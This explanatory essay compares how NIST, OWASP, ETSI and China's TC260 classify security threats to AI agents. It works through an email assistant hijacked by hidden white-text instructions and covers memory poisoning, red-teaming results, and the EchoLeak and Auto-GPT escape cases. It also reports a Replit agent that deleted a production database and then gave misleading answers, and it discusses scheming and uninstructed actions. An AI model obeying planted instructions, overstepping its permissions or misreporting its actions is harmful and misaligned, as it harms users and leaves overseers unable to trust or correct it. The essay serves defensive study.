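# How Chinese, European and American bodies classify security threats to AI agents

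## AI agents, attacks on them and the bodies that classify threats

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans steps and acts through software tools, with limited human direction. People use agents to sort mail, write and run code, browse the web and pay bills, so an attacker who gains influence over an agent also gains some of its owner's access. Standards bodies in China (TC260), Europe (ETSI, and the paired organisations CEN and CENELEC) and the United States (NIST) have each published schemes for classifying threats to agents, as has OWASP, an international non-profit. A classification scheme is a set of threat or risk categories with a rule for sorting threats into them. These schemes overlap a good deal but do not match. Most are voluntary, but some Chinese standards are legally binding.

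### What an agent adds to a language model

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. To make an agent, developers surround the model with other software. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, calls one layer of this software the harness. The harness feeds the model its prompts, carries out the actions the model requests and keeps track of the task from step to step. The agent acts through tools, which are programs or services it can call, such as a browser, a file system or a payment service. Some agents also load skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with scripts, for a particular task. Memory lets an agent store facts in one session and reuse them in another. Credentials, meaning passwords, keys and access tokens, let it log in to other systems. Many agents also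 hand parts of a job to other agents.

Each of these parts gives an attacker another way in. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026) with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It includes a scenario in which a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains the agent's access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Nobody notices for some time, because the logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work and other agents have come to rely on its output. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

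The term "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's working definition is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user, though the Forum acknowledges that the term covers very different products. Chinese regulators have proposed a mandatory standard for agents, and critics say its definition is unclear. The complaint matters more there because the definition would determine who has to comply.

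### Four attacks on an email assistant

Suppose that Maria, who runs a small shop, has an AI assistant that reads her inbox, sends mail, pays invoices and keeps notes on her suppliers. A stranger sends her an email with a hidden instruction, written in white text on a white background, to forward last month's invoices to a certain address. When Maria asks for a summary of her inbox, the assistant reads the hidden text and mistakes it for an order. It forwards the invoices and gives Maria an ordinary summary.

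This attack is an example of prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect because the attacker hid the text in material that the model reads. Typing the same instructions straight into the assistant would be direct prompt injection. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST calls indirect prompt injection "agent hijacking" when it causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. The attacker does not have to target Maria specifically. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that one such email, sent to a thousand inboxes, compromises every agent that follows the hidden instructions.

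The theft also involved tool misuse, because the assistant used a properly working send function in a harmful way. Tool misuse can also happen without hidden text. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an employee outside the IT group asks a software-patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

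The white line could instead contain a new bank account number for one of Maria's suppliers and an instruction to remember it. The assistant would save the number in its notes. When Maria asked it three weeks later to pay that supplier, the money would go to the attacker, even though she had already deleted the email. This is memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or hostile content in what an agent stores and later reuses.

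Maria might also install a calendar tool from a public directory, and the tool's author might slip hostile code into an update. That would be a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker compromises a component that the victim gets from someone else, such as a model, data set, tool or skill. The Frontier Model Forum observes that a compromised tool can run malicious code and can also return text that the model reads as instructions. An attack through the calendar tool therefore counts as both a supply-chain attack and prompt injection, just as the false bank account was both prompt injection and memory poisoning. Anyone who builds a classification scheme has to decide where to put such cases.

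### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases in which an attacker types commands into a web form field, such as the one for a name, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent. The developer's rules, Maria's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one run of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next token from the whole run. Developers can train a model to give priority to some text, or put markers around outside content, but the underlying mechanism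 still doesn't distinguish between the kinds of text. David C therefore thinks the weakness may never go away completely. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. The practical advice is to limit what the assistant can do, so that while it is reading a stranger's email it has no more power than the stranger has.

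This argument is about the model, but the software around the model can enforce a boundary that the model lacks. One design, CaMeL, turns the user's request into code in a restricted language and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that text from an email cannot become a command unnoticed. The Frontier Model Forum describes this guarantee as deterministic but warns that hard limits alone can make an agent less useful.

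CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. All 13 models failed at least once, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Some recent models do much better. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a fixed set of attacks that the security firm Gray Swan collected from such contests. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 9.2% for the best model from any other company and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest.

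Attackers who adapt succeed more often. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. It broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 scenarios, and in 18 when Anthropic switched on extra detectors. The test favored the attacker, since a real one would know the target less well and risk discovery with each failure. Added protection has worked better in browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on another Claude model succeeded in none of 129 scenarios when one filter checked incoming content and another checked outgoing actions, compared with a 3.7% success rate without the filters. The threat has therefore shrunk for the best-defended products but remains large for many others. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that an OWASP researcher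 was still calling it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

### What a classification scheme is for

Engineers use these schemes mainly for threat modelling. Before building Maria's assistant, a team would diagram its parts, mark each point where outside content comes in, and check which of the listed categories of attack could happen there. The team would then use the results to choose protections. If the assistant can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send messages out, it has what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three blocks the theft of the invoices.

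Testers also need categories, and their choice affects how informative a score is. Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over several kinds of work. The rate after 15 tries was 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 0.0% for agents that call tools. A buyer who saw only the average would learn little about the particular product they were buying. Categories matter even more in law, because a duty to protect against certain threats covers only what the definitions of those threats include.

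Schemes differ most in how they sort threats. If threats are sorted by the attacker's goal, the theft of Maria's invoices is a breach of confidentiality, grouped with other attacks that expose private data. If they are sorted by component, it falls under the model's input, or perhaps the email tool. If they are sorted by life-cycle stage (design, development, deployment, maintenance, retirement), it comes after deployment, although the mistake that allowed it was probably made during design. If they are sorted by harm, it belongs with other injuries to privacy, including ones that involve no attacker. NIST sorts mainly by the attacker's goal, ETSI mainly by life-cycle stage and TC260 mainly by broad families of risk, while OWASP ranks its entries by importance.

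No single rule for sorting threats is the correct one. Sorting by component suits an engineer who has to fix something, since each layer has its own protections, while sorting by harm suits a regulator who wants to know who gets hurt. Someone comparing two lists sorted by different rules may wrongly assume that a body is unconcerned about a threat because its list has no heading for it.

### Threat, vulnerability, risk and control

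Security specialists distinguish four things that the documents often conflate. A threat is something that could cause harm, such as a criminal who sends Maria a malicious email. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the threat succeed, such as the model's inability to separate data from instructions, or a permission to send mail to any address. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. A control is a measure that reduces risk. For example, a rule that Maria must approve any message to a new address lowers the risk even though the threat and the model's weakness remain.

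Even experts use terms such as "vulnerability" and "attack" loosely. David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability, while the Frontier Model Forum calls it an attack vector. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes it first as an inherited weakness of language models and then as a form of malicious exploitation under "behaviour risks". The guidance's five groups of risks (privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, accountability) mix vulnerabilities, such as excessive privilege, with attacks, such as prompt injection. A table that matches categories across documents can therefore pair a cause with its effect.

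Translation adds a further difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", which in English suggests protection from accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which suggests protection from attackers. TC260's best-known document on AI risk has the official English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*, and Sheehan and Singer (2025) use that translation in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. But in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), SESEC, the European standards bodies' liaison office in China, translates the same Chinese word as "security" when it gives the field of the committee's new working group as "AI security". Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, covers job losses and loss of control (an AI system acting in ways its operators do not intend and cannot stop) as well as technical flaws.

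Vocabulary does not explain all of that breadth. The Australian guidance, written in English by cyber security agencies, also lists deceptive behaviour by AI systems among its security risks, along with an agent that switches off security updates because someone told it to maximise uptime.

### The bodies and the force of their documents

**TC260**, the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity, develops China's national cybersecurity standards. It dates from April 2002, according to UNIDIR's *Cyber Policy Portal Database*, and formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China. Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power* explains that this agency coordinates policy while institutes attached to ministries develop the technical standards. One of those institutes, the China Electronics Standardization Institute, is TC260's secretariat. The Cyberspace Administration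 of China, the internet regulator, has more influence over the committee. Its deputy director Wang Jingtao chairs TC260, according to the agenda that SESEC (2026) published for the spring meetings, and Sheehan and Singer place TC260 under the regulator.

Foreign companies also take part in TC260. USITO's *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* recorded the committee's opening to them in 2016. TC260's AI security working group, set up in spring 2026, has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens.

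The prefix on a Chinese national document shows how binding it is. GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z technical guidance. TC260's secretariat also issues practice guides, which are non-binding and faster to produce than a national standard. Recommended standards can still matter in practice. *China proposes significant amendments to the national standard on personal information protection* (Li and Zhou, 2026) notes that one GB/T standard on personal data has no binding force, yet regulators widely use it as a benchmark for compliance with the law. A practice guide can also quickly lead to work on a national standard. In March 2026 the secretariat published a draft practice guide on home cameras, and at meetings that began on 31 March a working group was already discussing a national standard based on it.

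**ETSI**, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is an independent non-profit association in France. Companies, public agencies and universities from Europe and well beyond join it directly. An AI security expert at the Chinese company Huawei is vice chair of its group on securing AI and spoke at TC260's plenary in March 2026. ETSI's standards and technical specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

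**CEN and CENELEC** are two private non-profit associations in Brussels, and CENELEC covers electrical engineering. Their members are the national standards organisations of 34 European countries, through which experts from companies and elsewhere usually take part. A joint CEN and CENELEC committee is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. The EU recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI as its official standards organisations. Only they can produce a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that do are legally presumed to meet the part of the law it covers.

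The National Institute of Standards and Technology (**NIST**) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. It cannot regulate companies, which follow its AI guidance voluntarily. However, federal agencies must apply some of its security standards, and contracts can require others. NIST seeks public comment on its drafts and works closely with industry. For example, CAISI worked with Britain's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan and several AI developers on the hijacking contest. Sheehan and Singer liken TC260's framework to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework because neither is binding, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding rules much faster.

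**OWASP**, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a volunteer non-profit with an international membership. Its foundation is registered in the United States, but OWASP is not an American government body. Anyone can contribute to its projects, and security professionals around the world do. Its lists have no legal force, but they are influential because practitioners use them, including some in government. For example, David C, writing for a British agency, cites OWASP's ranking of prompt injection as the number one attack on language-model applications, then organises the advice around an ETSI specification.

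## NIST: attacks sorted by the attacker's goal

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), numbered NIST AI 100-2, sets out NIST's main scheme for classifying attacks on AI. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data, rather than ordinary attacks on the computers that run it. The report's six authors came from NIST, Northeastern University, Cisco and Britain's AI Security Institute. Following the report is voluntary, as with NIST's other AI guidance. NIST released a draft successor on 9 November 2026 and is taking comments until 18 December, so the March 2025 edition is still the latest final version.

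### Five questions about an attack

The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system it targets, the stage of the system's life when it happens, what the attacker wants, what the attacker can control and how much the attacker knows.

The two types of system are predictive and generative. Predictive systems, such as spam filters and the software that reads road signs for a car, sort or forecast things. Generative systems, including the language models inside agents, produce text, images or other content. Each type has its own diagram and list of attacks, though many attacks appear in both.

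Attacks can happen at two stages, training and deployment. An attacker who can reach a spam filter's training data can poison it, for example by adding mislabelled messages that teach the filter to let certain mail through. Once a model is deployed, attackers manipulate its inputs instead, for example by altering a stop sign so that a car reads it as a speed limit sign. Generative models are more exposed during training because developers collect so much of their data from the web. Some data sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and fill them with malicious text.

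The main headings are the attacker's goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker stops other people from using the system. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system serve the attacker's purposes instead of its intended ones. In a privacy compromise, the attacker obtains restricted information, such as personal data or the inner workings of the model. Security specialists usually say "confidentiality", but researchers in this field already used "privacy" for both kinds of information, and Vassilev and colleagues kept that word.

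For generative systems, NIST adds a fourth attacker goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its output. The usual method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. The index of attacks also has a fifth heading, supply-chain attacks, which are a way into a system rather than a goal.

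For what the attacker can control, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities against predictive systems and four against generative ones. The four are these:

| The attacker controls | What the attacker does | Attacks this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Adds or changes examples | Data poisoning |
| Queries | Sends text to the model, as any user can | Direct prompt injection, theft of hidden instructions or of details about the model |
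| Resources | Edits documents or web pages that the model will read | Indirect prompt injection |
| The model | Changes its parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service | Model poisoning, removal of trained refusals |

An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete, in white-box attacks, to minimal, in black-box attacks, where the attacker can still send queries. Few real attackers have complete knowledge, but testers assume it to see how a system would fare in the worst case.

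### Where prompt injection goes

In a direct prompting attack (code NISTAML.018), the attacker is the system's main user. The attack is called direct prompt injection when the user's text overrides more trusted instructions, such as the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. The user may want to misuse the model, read the system prompt, or make an agent call its tools in harmful ways, so these attacks can fall under misuse, privacy or integrity.

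Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) comes from a third party, and the main user is often the victim. It can serve at least three of the goals. An attacker can damage availability by telling the model to finish an endless task before it answers, or by forbidding it to use its search tool. False summaries and hijacked agents count as violations of integrity. In one privacy example, which is almost exactly what happened to Maria, a model built into an email program forwards messages to an attacker's inbox. NIST gives that outcome its own code, NISTAML.039, "compromising connected resources". In another example, a malicious email tells the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, so the attack spreads like a worm.

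Whether an attack is direct or indirect therefore depends on who supplies the text, regardless of what it contains. This matters for defence because a company can ban a user who keeps attacking its chatbot, but banning Maria would not stop the stranger who emailed her.

One technique can serve several goals, so the same code appears under several headings. An analyst who reports only "NISTAML.015" has said how the attacker got in but not what the attacker did next. MITRE ATLAS, another American catalogue, is organised around attackers' tactics and techniques. The text of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses two codes, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, that are missing from its index, and the publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the index's first page. These errors matter little to a reader, but they make it harder to build a crosswalk, a table matching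 one document's categories to another's.

### What the 2025 edition leaves out

Vassilev and colleagues devote two paragraphs to agents. They note that agents inherit the weaknesses of generative models and that tools make attacks more dangerous, because an attacker who hijacks an agent can run code or steal data. They describe security research on agents as still in its early stages.

The index has no entry for tool misuse or memory poisoning. The closest attack to memory poisoning targets a retrieval system, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. A single planted document can steer the system's answers, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Hostile code in Maria's calendar tool would also mostly fall outside their classification. They acknowledge that third-party plugins are a supply-chain risk, but they classify only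 attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave the rest to ordinary cybersecurity. They also exclude failures that involve no attacker.

A less obvious problem is that the taxonomy defines the attacker's goals mostly by damage to the AI system itself. An availability breakdown, for instance, means that people cannot get the AI system's outputs or functions. If a hijacked agent deletes all of its owner's files, the files are no longer available to the owner, but the agent still works. The taxonomy classes this as an integrity violation because the agent did what the attacker wanted. Unauthorised payments and phishing campaigns are classed the same way. Most of what a hijacked agent can do therefore falls under integrity, a heading that gives little idea of how serious the harm is.

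### Measuring agent hijacking

CAISI had already run into that last difficulty when it measured hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The testers used AgentDojo, a free framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attacker's instruction to do something else. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

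The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks aimed at this model, developing them on a random sample of the office tasks and testing them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker could succeed without knowing much about the product.

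Both measurements used the same model. The 11% measured its resistance to attacks that were already public, but a buyer could easily have mistaken that for resistance to attacks in general. Gray Swan's tests of Fable 5.1, a much newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, point to the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

CAISI also compared five tasks that an attacker might make the agent do. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email the user's five largest files to the attacker, delete the originals and the sent message, then send the user a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. Getting the agent to download and run a malicious script was both easy and very dangerous, since an attacker who can run code on someone's computer can do much else. All five attacks enter by the same route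 and have the same code in the taxonomy, NISTAML.015.

When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always succeed. The lower figure suggests that attacks nearly always failed in some scenarios but succeeded within a few attempts in others.

The red-teaming contest with 13 models, about a year later, tested agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. CAISI and its partners also used the data to study how attacks transfer between models. Some families of attack worked across many models and scenarios, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that beat the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold. A test set collected from attacks on weak models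 would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

### Harm from a model that nobody has attacked

CAISI asked the public for evidence on the security of agents in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, published on 8 January 2026 with comments due by 9 March. The request is a non-binding set of questions, but its introduction sorts the risks of agents in a new way.

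CAISI sets aside flaws that agents share with other software, such as a weak login system, and divides the risks that come from having a model inside into three groups by source. The first is attacks on the model, either by poisoning its training data or by hiding instructions in material it reads. The second is backdoors, hidden triggers deliberately placed in a model to change its behaviour. The third is uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability.

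CAISI gives two examples of how a model can cause harm without being compromised. The first is specification gaming, in which a model follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. The uptime-maximising agent in the Australian guidance would fit this description. The second is pursuing misaligned objectives, which are aims the model's developers did not intend.

Neither example has a place in the 2025 taxonomy. Adding one would take more than a new code, because the taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and neither example has an attacker. CAISI could include these cases because it sorts by the source of the problem, but it kept the traditional test of what counts as a security matter. A model that gives bad medical advice without being hacked would not obviously qualify, whereas one that publishes its owner's passwords would.

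The newer scheme is narrower than the older one in other ways. CAISI asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. Maria's assistant qualifies because it sends mail and pays bills, but a version that only summarised her inbox probably would not. CAISI also said it did not want comments on people using agents to carry out cyberattacks, although misuse is one of the four attacker goals the taxonomy lists for generative systems. CAISI did not explain how a deliberate backdoor differs from data poisoning, which is one way to create a backdoor. It may have meant a backdoor that a supplier builds in.

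The trade publication MeriTalk saw the request as part of a push by the Trump administration to move NIST's AI work away from existential risk and towards practical security, but misaligned models stayed on the agenda. Some responses wanted more attention to them. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned that agents could pose new threats that lead to loss of control. Its response, summarised in its *All Governances Papers*, recommended more research on scheming (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) and on models that can tell when they are being tested. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, raised human control and the resilience of society as a whole. Both organisations held these views long before CAISI's request, so their responses are weak evidence of opinion in industry. A brief from the America First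 Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, is perhaps more telling. It divides the problem in much the same way, into poisoned models, hijacked agents and agents that misbehave because developers cannot guarantee reliable behaviour.

In October 2026 the US government published guidance on agents that misbehave without an attacker. The guidance uses "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to make that change. CAISI, which now appears as CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), wrote the guidance with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

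NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set on the task or on human oversight. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a stranger's email makes Maria's assistant forward her invoices, the incident falls under NISTAML.015 and is not a control incident. If the assistant forwards them on its own initiative, against its operator's rules, that could be a control incident, and no code in the taxonomy covers it. The forwarded email could look the same in both cases, so an investigator may find it hard to tell them apart.

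The guidance lists ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, and checking that containment works before the agent resumes. The last two are notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

### The draft successor to the taxonomy

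The new draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems and has a separate index for them, according to the bulletin announcing it (NIST, 2026). NIST gave these attacks two paragraphs 20 months earlier and now treats them as the main subject. The rule for sorting has changed much less. The abstract of the draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), still describes a hierarchy of learning methods, life-cycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST has also moved the draft out of the AI 100-2 series and given it a new number, SP 2400-102, so anyone who cites the old codes will have to check whether they carry over once NIST finishes the text.

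### From attack codes to controls

Attack categories help protect systems only once someone matches them with controls. NIST's main catalogue of controls is SP 800-53, which federal agencies must use for their information systems. It covers computing in general, and NIST plans to adapt it to AI through overlays. NIST opened this project in August 2025 with an announcement, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, which describes an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance that NIST derives by tailoring a standard baseline.

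The most detailed account of the method is an outline for predictive AI that NIST (2026) released in January. NIST first matches attacks in the 2025 taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53. It next identifies the controls that an organisation should already have if it follows the moderate-impact baseline. It then adjusts the wording of the chosen controls for AI.

The outline uses control AC-06, least privilege, as an example. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access it needs. The control is already in the moderate baseline, so the overlay adds an explanation that the organisation should keep working out the minimum access rights for models and data pipelines, as well as for people, throughout the system's life. The template for each control ends with a space for the code of the relevant attack.

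NIST has not published an overlay for agents, but the method is easy to try on Maria's assistant. An engineer would start from NISTAML.015 and look for controls that limit the damage, such as least privilege and SC-07(10), which is meant to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorised removal of data). Under these controls, the assistant might be allowed to read the whole inbox but send attachments only to addresses that Maria has approved.

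When an uncompromised model causes harm, the engineer has no attack code to start from, so an overlay built strictly by this method could miss that harm. The practical loss may be small, because a limit on where the assistant can send attachments works equally well whether the harmful action originates with an outsider or with the model itself. Other controls would not carry over as easily. For example, a filter that looks for hidden instructions in incoming mail would not help, because there would be no such instructions to find.

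The project has separate use cases for single agents and multi-agent systems. DHInsights, a trade publication, gives office copilots and coding assistants as examples of single agents, and describes multi-agent systems as agents that coordinate to complete complex workflows. Multi-agent systems raise new questions about privilege, such as whether an agent that delegates part of a job should also pass on its permissions.

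NIST intends to cover both cases in one volume, NISTIR 8605D, the last of five. Its January plan called for drafts of the first two volumes, neither of them about agents, by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year (April to June). The whole series would be final in 2027 if resources allowed. When NIST updated the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, on 20 October 2026, the page still offered the January outline for download and listed the agent overlays as proposed use cases, with no draft of either. The main change was the project's name, from COSAiS to COSIS.

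### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched a broader programme, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, on 17 February 2026. It has no threat categories of its own. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the goal is agents that people can adopt with confidence, that act securely for their users and that work with one another. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three lines of work: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, open protocols for agents to communicate, and research on agent identity and security testing. The page also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim and describes plans for American leadership on agents in international standards bodies.

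That page, which NIST last updated on 18 February, listed consultations but no finished standards. NIST invited responses to CAISI's request for information by 9 March and comments on a concept paper about agent identity by 2 April. It also offered listening sessions for particular sectors. The identity work continued in the autumn, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission to act.

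## OWASP: ranked lists of agent risks

OWASP picks the ten risks that it thinks developers should deal with first, whereas NIST tries to classify every attack on an AI system in its taxonomy. OWASP's GenAI Security Project has published a top-ten list for applications built on language models since 2023, and it added one for agents in December 2025. OWASP has since produced lists for narrower subjects. Following any of the lists is voluntary.

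### How volunteers make a top 10

The GenAI Security Project had more than 30,000 members by September 2026, according to OWASP (2026), and its sponsors include security companies such as F5 and WitnessAI. OWASP (2025) credits the project's list of agent risks to more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a core team of nine, a public consultation that included NIST, Airbus and JPMorgan, and a review by a board of experts.

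Apostol Vassilev, the lead author of NIST's taxonomy, is a member of that board. Sotiropoulos, who chaired work on the list, also wrote guidance that is now part of an ETSI standard. The schemes may agree in places partly because the same people worked on them.

The rankings combine data and opinion. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP based the 2026 list on language models partly on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them detailed enough to use. Practitioners also voted. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote, near the top in the data and seventh on the final list.

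OWASP ranked prompt injection first despite low incident counts. Vulnerability databases mostly record flaws in particular products, so an email that fooled one company's assistant may never appear in them. Low counts therefore don't show that defences are working, although Invicti, which sells security software, takes them as a sign of that. According to Citadelo, OWASP advises that developers cannot prevent prompt injection and should design systems on the assumption that the model will be fooled.

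A high rank on an OWASP list means that informed people think a risk deserves early attention. It does not measure how often the risk occurs, since nobody knows how many agents are running or how many attacks go unreported. It also does not measure how severe the risk is in a particular product. A hidden instruction does little to an assistant that can only write summaries, but the same instruction could empty a user's bank account if the assistant can make payments. OWASP describes its top 10s as awareness documents and offers a separate standard, AISVS, for controls that a tester can check.

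Even the meaning of the agent list's order is unclear. Auth0's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications Lessons* describes the entries as ordered from most to least critical. But *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by the list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, does not call the numbering a ranking.

### The ten agent risks

The codes begin with ASI, for the Agentic Security Initiative, the OWASP group that wrote the list.

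| Code | Risk | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | An attacker hides new goals in text that the agent reads, and the agent pursues them |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way |
| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits or passes on credentials that give more access than the task calls for |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The agent relies on a hostile or altered tool, prompt, model or outside agent |
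| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code, often because of text from an attacker |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | An attacker plants false content in what the agent stores or retrieves, and the agent later relies on it |
| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One agent's mistake or corrupted output spreads through other agents that act on it |
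| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds authoritative |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own |

Sotiropoulos and his co-authors name an incident for six of the ten risks. Their example of goal hijack is EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In a variant Sotiropoulos describes, an attacker sends a company an email containing a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, it sends the conversation and earlier attachments to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything suspicious.

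The example of tool misuse is Amazon Q, a coding assistant that used legitimate tools destructively. The supply-chain example involves a tool that connects agents to GitHub, where developers store code. An attacker could make the tool return text suggesting further steps. The agent took this text as guidance and carried out the steps with its own credentials.

The example for ASI05 involves Auto-GPT, an early open-source agent that followed instructions on a web page to download and run a script. It ran the script inside a Docker container, which is meant to isolate programs from the rest of the computer, but the script escaped. In the memory example, an attacker put false content into the long-term memory of Google's Gemini, which gave wrong answers weeks later.

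The incident for ASI10 involved no attacker. A coding agent from Replit, a software company, invented a maintenance task for itself and deleted a customer's production database. It then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. People disagree about whether failures without an attacker belong on a security list.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues say that these "are not theoretical risks", but they name no incident for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, and Sotiropoulos's slides offer scenarios instead. In the ASI03 scenario, a powerful coding agent's access token leaks to a less privileged agent, and an attacker uses that agent to make private code public. In the ASI07 scenario, an attacker registers a fake agent under a copied description, and other agents start sending it instructions. In the ASI08 scenario, a monitoring agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and the defence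 agents that trust it shut down the network. All of these are plausible, but there is less evidence for them than for the risks with named incidents. Even the Auto-GPT case was a demonstration by the security firm Positive Security, not a crime.

### Least agency

Least privilege, the usual protection against misuse of access, does not fully protect against misuse of an agent. Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* points out that in tool misuse the agent stays within its authorised privileges. Maria's assistant has to be able to pay invoices, so least privilege would still allow it to make payments, and a hijacker could use that access.

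OWASP recommends "least agency", which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* defines as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. Maria could let the assistant pay suppliers it has paid before, up to a small sum, and require her approval for anything else. She could also use an ordinary script instead of an agent to sort invoices into folders.

Some evidence supports the emphasis on autonomy. Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* reviews nine publicly documented incidents with AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, including wiped drives and a deleted database. The company, which sells AI security services, attributes all nine to legitimate tools with too much authority and too little containment. In at least three, the permission system was on but failed. Nine cases is a small sample, but they suggest that developers who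 screen only for hostile input will miss many risks.

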